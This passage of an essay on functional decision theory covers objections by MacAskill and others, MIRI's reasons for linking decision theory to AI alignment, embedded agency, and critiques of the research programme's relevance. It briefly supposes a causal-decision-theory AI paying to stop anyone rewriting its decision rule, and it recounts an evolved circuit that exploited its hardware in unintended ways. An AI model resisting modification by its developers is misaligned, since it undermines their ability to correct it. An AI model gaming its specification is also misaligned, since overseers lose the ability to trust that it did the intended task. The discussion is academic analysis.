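Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than three-quarters of the time. If he is right with probability *q*, a payer can expect *q* − ½ dollars and a refuser 1 − *q*, because the predictor sometimes pays a refuser by mistake.

MacAskill can accept all of these figures. He proposes that causal decision theorists assess characters as well as acts, and say that it is best to be someone who pays even though paying is irrational. The bet persuades only those who already think that a good policy makes each act under it rational. The editor himself conceded that MIRI's case for weighing effects beyond those downstream of the agent hadn't been as compelling as he would like. He also compared judging FDT by Bomb to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that crashed. But unlike those passengers, who didn't know their plane would crash, the agent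 in Bomb has read the note.

Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, the agent can follow the policy of taking Left unless there is a bomb in it. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor leaves that box empty. In the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor errs, the agent sees the bomb and pays $100. Updateless decision theory then gives the same answer as MacAskill, and the two differ only if the simulation also sees a bomb.

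In that version, some defenders of FDT say that the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, and that if she is, taking Left saves the real person $100. The 2026 essay answers that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about the real person anyway. A commenter replied that if an agent can tell herself apart from the simulation, the difference might affect her choice and make the simulation a poor predictor.

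Bomb is a harsher version of the transparent-box problem, which Levinstein and Soares leave out, so a philosopher could accept every verdict in their paper and still pay the $100 in Bomb.

### Which things run the same algorithm?

MacAskill's objection about algorithms is more of a threat to the published argument. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like a familiar one, except that it shows a minus sign when, and only when, the familiar one doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same function if the foreign convention is reversed. MacAskill thinks no fact beyond the two physical processes settles which algorithm either machine runs.

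Applying Levinstein and Soares's minimal rule requires a standard for what counts as an instance of the same function. MacAskill argues that a generous standard does not help, because under it a physical process can count as running many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy matched the agent's algorithm under some interpretation, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

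Demski thinks that other decision theories have similar difficulties, and that FDT makes them explicit. A commenter on the 2026 essay suggested that two processes count as the same for the agent's purposes if working out one lets her predict what the other will do. The reversed calculators pass this test, whatever their signs mean. But the test still needs an explanation of why a gene that predicts her choice doesn't pass as well.

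MacAskill also argues that most predictors wouldn't need to run anyone's algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and FDT would then recommend taking both. He thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT. Levinstein and Soares accept the same result in their eye-color example, but it weakens their case less because they don't use Newcomb's problem as evidence. They do have to assume that Death's appointment book depends on the agent's decision algorithm rather than on statistics about groups.

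MacAskill also objects to how FDT handles the boundary between the two kinds of predictor. He imagines a physical process that influences both people's choices and the money in the box, and then gradually makes it more like an agent predicting those choices. At some point a tiny change would switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one. The MIRI editor replied that decisions often switch suddenly, as when a small rise in price sends a traveler to another hotel. But the traveler is almost indifferent between the hotels at that point, while in Newcomb's problem a million dollars may be at stake. The reply would work if dependence on an algorithm came in degrees, but FDT has no account of that yet.

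The 2026 essay makes the point clearer by imagining two predictors who always make the same predictions. One checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time, and the other runs a simulation that errs in exactly the same cases. The essay claims that FDT recommends taking both boxes with the first predictor and only one with the second, which seems absurd if their predictions never differ. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if the simulation's output always follows the gene, the agent's decision procedure doesn't affect it, so FDT recommends taking both boxes in both cases.

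### How many philosophers accept it?

It is unclear whether Levinstein himself accepts functional decision theory. The University of Illinois profile *Ben Levinstein*, which dates from before his promotion from assistant to associate professor, describes him as a proponent "(on some days)" of the theory. The 2026 essay at first counted him as its one academic follower. Its author then issued a correction saying that Levinstein doesn't hold the view and that the number is "literally zero", but gave no source for either statement.

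The 2024 article on EDT is the best evidence of Levinstein's later view of FDT in his own words, though he wrote it with Isaacs. They defend FDT against the charge of managing the news, "whatever the merits or demerits" of the theory. They expect causal decision theorists to object that FDT gives the wrong verdicts, relies on the wrong counterfactuals and perhaps has bad metaphysics, and they don't answer any of these objections. This is much weaker support than Levinstein gave FDT in 2020, but it isn't a retraction. His recent publications listed by the University of Illinois include another decision theory article with Isaacs, "Decision Theory without Luminosity", and work on whether language models have beliefs.

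Nobody has surveyed decision theorists about FDT, so the figure of zero supporters is one critic's impression. A commenter objected that it leaves out philosophers at AI companies and other research organizations, and said that a significant share of those philosophers accept some form of the theory. Decision theorists who reject FDT can also still accept one-boxing, which Ahmed, Spohn and others defend on different grounds.

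In an earlier online debate, one participant argued that publication in *The Journal of Philosophy* had taken FDT out of the "crank category", whether or not the theory is right. That seems fair, but good journals don't require referees to agree with a paper. The referees of "Cheating Death in Damascus" could recommend publication without accepting that anyone should ever take the box with the bomb. Schwarz says the arguments in published papers rarely convince him, and he thought even the paper he criticized could probably have been published after more revision.

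## Why did MIRI think decision theory mattered for aligning AI?

MIRI's 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The system's designers have to specify those goals, and it has to let them correct their mistakes. It also has to choose well in situations that nobody foresaw, and the agenda includes decision theory for this reason. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* was one of six papers supporting the agenda, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

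Soares and Fallenstein argue in the agenda that testing alone can't establish this kind of reliability. In one experiment, a program that evolves circuit designs was supposed to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program wouldn't have found this trick on a simulated circuit board, and a more intelligent system might find stranger tricks. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted to understand in advance what problem such a system is supposed to solve.

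Soares and Fallenstein compare the problem to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but his description shows what practical chess programs approximate. The two researchers wanted a similar definition of the best available action, even if no computer could ever calculate it.

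### An agent inside its world

The obvious definition is to pick the action that would have the best result, which requires working out what would happen if the agent took each one. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will take only one of those actions. Working out the results of the others means asking what would happen if a fixed program gave a different output, which is the counterlogical that FDT can't yet handle.

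*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why standard theories overlook this problem. In its example, Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through the controller and never has to think about himself. A robot called Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so her choice is just another fact about that world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, resembles Alexei, whereas any real AI system is in Emmy's position.

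Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a program that can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own source code and searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it can prove that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If there were a proof of the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing", the program would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which the program can prove this has a proof. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof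 and takes the $5.

Making the agent act at random now and then doesn't fully solve the problem. The agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job, whose interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but nobody would hire her if stealing were her normal behavior.

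Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody can say exactly what "would happen if" means for an agent that understands itself. They don't expect real machines to turn down $10. CDT avoids the false proof by setting the action directly, but someone must first identify the action as a single node in a causal graph. In a detailed enough description, many transistors produce the action, and they might overheat if the agent thinks too hard. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT doesn't explain how to draw the graph in such cases.

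### Copies, predictors and self-repair

A program can also meet copies of itself, or people who have read its code. This makes the twin prisoner's dilemma less far-fetched for an AI than for a person, and the resemblance needn't be perfect. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. Agents who cooperate then average

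0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

while agents who defect average

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

CDT still recommends defecting, because defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player chooses. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI could be in this position with its own programmers, who might predict its choices with 90% accuracy.

An agent can also lose by using information if others can predict what it will do. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice gets a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. This policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card costs 25 cents. An updateless agent would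 keep its card hidden even when the card is low. But this requires its earlier self to have foreseen every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI can't be relied on to replace a bad decision rule, even when the rule costs it money. They imagine a CDT agent that will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, under CDT, the agent should rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, because this raises its payoff from 1 to 2. If it misses that chance, it should not make the same change after the copying, because each copy now treats the other's choice as independent of its own.

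The same thing happens in the virus case that Soares repeated to his anonymous reader. A follower of CDT might even pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from rewriting it to refuse the researcher's demand, because it expects the threat to come either way and thinks refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying.

This is a good reason not to build a CDT agent and trust it to improve itself, but it doesn't show that its designers should reject CDT. If they write the refusal into the original code, the researcher will find it there. Their choice causally affects the researcher's prediction, so CDT recommends building an AI that refuses.

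### A standard or a procedure?

Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's research communications, denied that MIRI's interest in these cases was a plan to install FDT in an AI. In late 2019, in the comments on *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he said that the strange and inconsistent advice CDT and EDT give suggested to him that people had misunderstood something basic about how decisions work. He said the main reason for the work had never been a fear that developers would build CDT into their systems. He didn't mind if good reasoning arose in an AI without anyone having designed it explicitly, as long as the system was safe and its safety-relevant properties weren't obscured.

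The earlier documents mostly support him. Soares and Fallenstein say that they aren't directly looking for practical algorithms. But the agenda warns that systems using causal reasoning "could systematically act in undesirable ways" even if their goals were good. So fear of an AI with a bad decision rule was one of the original reasons, even if it wasn't the main one.

A commenter sympathetic to CDT suggested in the same discussion that philosophers usually want a standard for whether a choice is rational, while AI researchers want a procedure that will work well when built into a system. Someone can accept CDT as the standard and still build an AI that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because building it that way causes the predictor to fill the box. The commenter knew several people who favored CDT and didn't think any of them wanted AI systems to follow it consistently.

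This explains part of the disagreement, because a philosopher can reject FDT and still agree with MIRI about what to build in most cases. But Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a "normative principle for action", which makes it a rival standard, and Bensinger said that MIRI's researchers cared mainly about the standard. He thought it counted against CDT that its followers would want to stop following it. The commenter agreed that this was some evidence against CDT, but found it worse that FDT can tell people to do what will definitely harm them, as in MacAskill's Bomb. This dispute about rationality would remain even if everyone agreed on how to build an AI.

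In July 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed giving up the claim about rationality and treating FDT as a description of the commitments a person should make in advance. On this view, someone who has made those commitments takes the box with the bomb because she is keeping a commitment that was worth making. A causal decision theorist could accept this proposal, but it abandons the main claim of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, that CDT gives the wrong answer about what to do.

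MIRI's researchers also disagreed about what FDT was. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger 2021) records a conversation between Bensinger, Demski, Scott Garrabrant and two philosophers from Open Philanthropy, which funded MIRI. One of the philosophers, Joe Carlsmith, had taken FDT to be roughly an updateless version of CDT. Garrabrant replied by separating three questions: whether an agent should identify with her algorithm or her body, whether she should reason in the style of CDT or EDT, and whether she should be updateless. He thought FDT was mostly about the first. Demski considered the other two still open. Bensinger said the longer paper on FDT was meant to be updateless but neutral between CDT and EDT, and that it used a version closer to CDT because this seemed easier to explain.

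Garrabrant leaned somewhat toward the view that an ideal reasoner would follow an updateless form of EDT, though he warned that it could be catastrophic for a real agent to pretend to be ideal. The case against EDT in "Cheating Death in Damascus" doesn't rule this view out, because an updateless follower of EDT also refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail. Before any letter arrives, a policy of never paying has the better expected result.

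The other philosopher, Nick Beckstead, asked how a voter should estimate how many extra votes her decision brings her candidate if similar people decide as she does. Demski suggested looking at how strongly their decisions correlate with hers. He added that if this kind of reasoning would change her vote, she probably resembles very few other voters and should mostly count just her own vote. This rule of thumb is sensible but doesn't supply the missing theory of similarity.

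One version of updateless decision theory is precise enough to write as a program, but it has obvious faults. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game in which two players each name a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars if the total is 10 or less. When the program plays a human who knows it can predict her, she names 9. The program predicts this and names 1, so being the better predictor leaves it with less money than she gets.

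### Doubts about relevance

The agenda groups decision theory with other research under the heading "highly reliable agent designs". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls this one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed it in 2017, after he and others there had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it.

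Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's argument. He thought CDT and AIXI were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave a mature version of the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned systems, assuming little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to around 10% when he took other research into account.

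He had found no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone to fix or design a real AI system. The research also had few strong supporters among AI researchers, including the computer science professors who had reviewed some of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. He had more hope for training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

Dewey was more positive about the philosophy. He was fairly sure that MIRI had significantly advanced decision theory, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied the work told him so. He blamed its lack of support among other philosophers on social factors and poor communication. MacAskill and Schwarz have since published detailed objections, which makes that explanation less convincing.

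His doubts about relevance have held up better. Developers train today's leading systems on data and feedback, without giving them an explicit rule for choosing actions. Such a system might act as CDT recommends in one situation and as EDT recommends in another. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales questions a related claim, that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility because others could exploit them if they didn't. He argues that this doesn't follow, and that a formal model of an AI's decision procedure is sometimes not what matters most.

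MIRI's researchers had answers to some of this. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* assumes a utility function only for simplicity, and says that the same problems arise however an agent's preferences are represented. Demski and Garrabrant deny that they are linking each puzzle directly to a way an AI could fail. They compare their work to basic science and worry that developers will build powerful systems while using the wrong concepts of agency. They also think ordinary AI research is unlikely to clear up the confusion by itself.

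That worry is reasonable but hard to test, because it doesn't predict any particular failure. It also doesn't explain how developers would use the better concepts. At the end of 2017, MIRI said it hoped to help steer developers toward designs they could understand, because it didn't expect that most other designs could be aligned without years of delay. The field instead scaled up large neural networks, whose reasoning their developers only partly understand. A theory of ideal choice could still help people judge what these systems do, but it doesn't explain how to train them to do better.

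### What became of the programme

MIRI began dividing its effort before "Cheating Death in Damascus" came out. In July 2016 it announced a second agenda, on machine learning, and planned to spend about half its time on it. By the end of 2017 MIRI was hiring engineers to try further approaches, and a year later it said it would keep most of its new research private by default. In 2020 Soares reported that these newer approaches had largely failed. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and its agent foundations team left.

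Other researchers still work on the underlying problem, although MIRI's own programme has ended. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the common claim that AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its world, and try to state the failures precisely and prove that they occur. They concentrate on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Hutter, who invented AIXI, works at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University.

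Researchers have also begun to test how language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues gave models some questions with agreed answers and others on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favor EDT on the second. The researchers' reason for studying this is close to MIRI's. They expect that AI systems will often deal with others that reason in similar ways.

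But their study is about the older dispute between CDT and EDT and doesn't test FDT as a separate theory. A model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem could be following either EDT or FDT. XOR Blackmail would help tell them apart.
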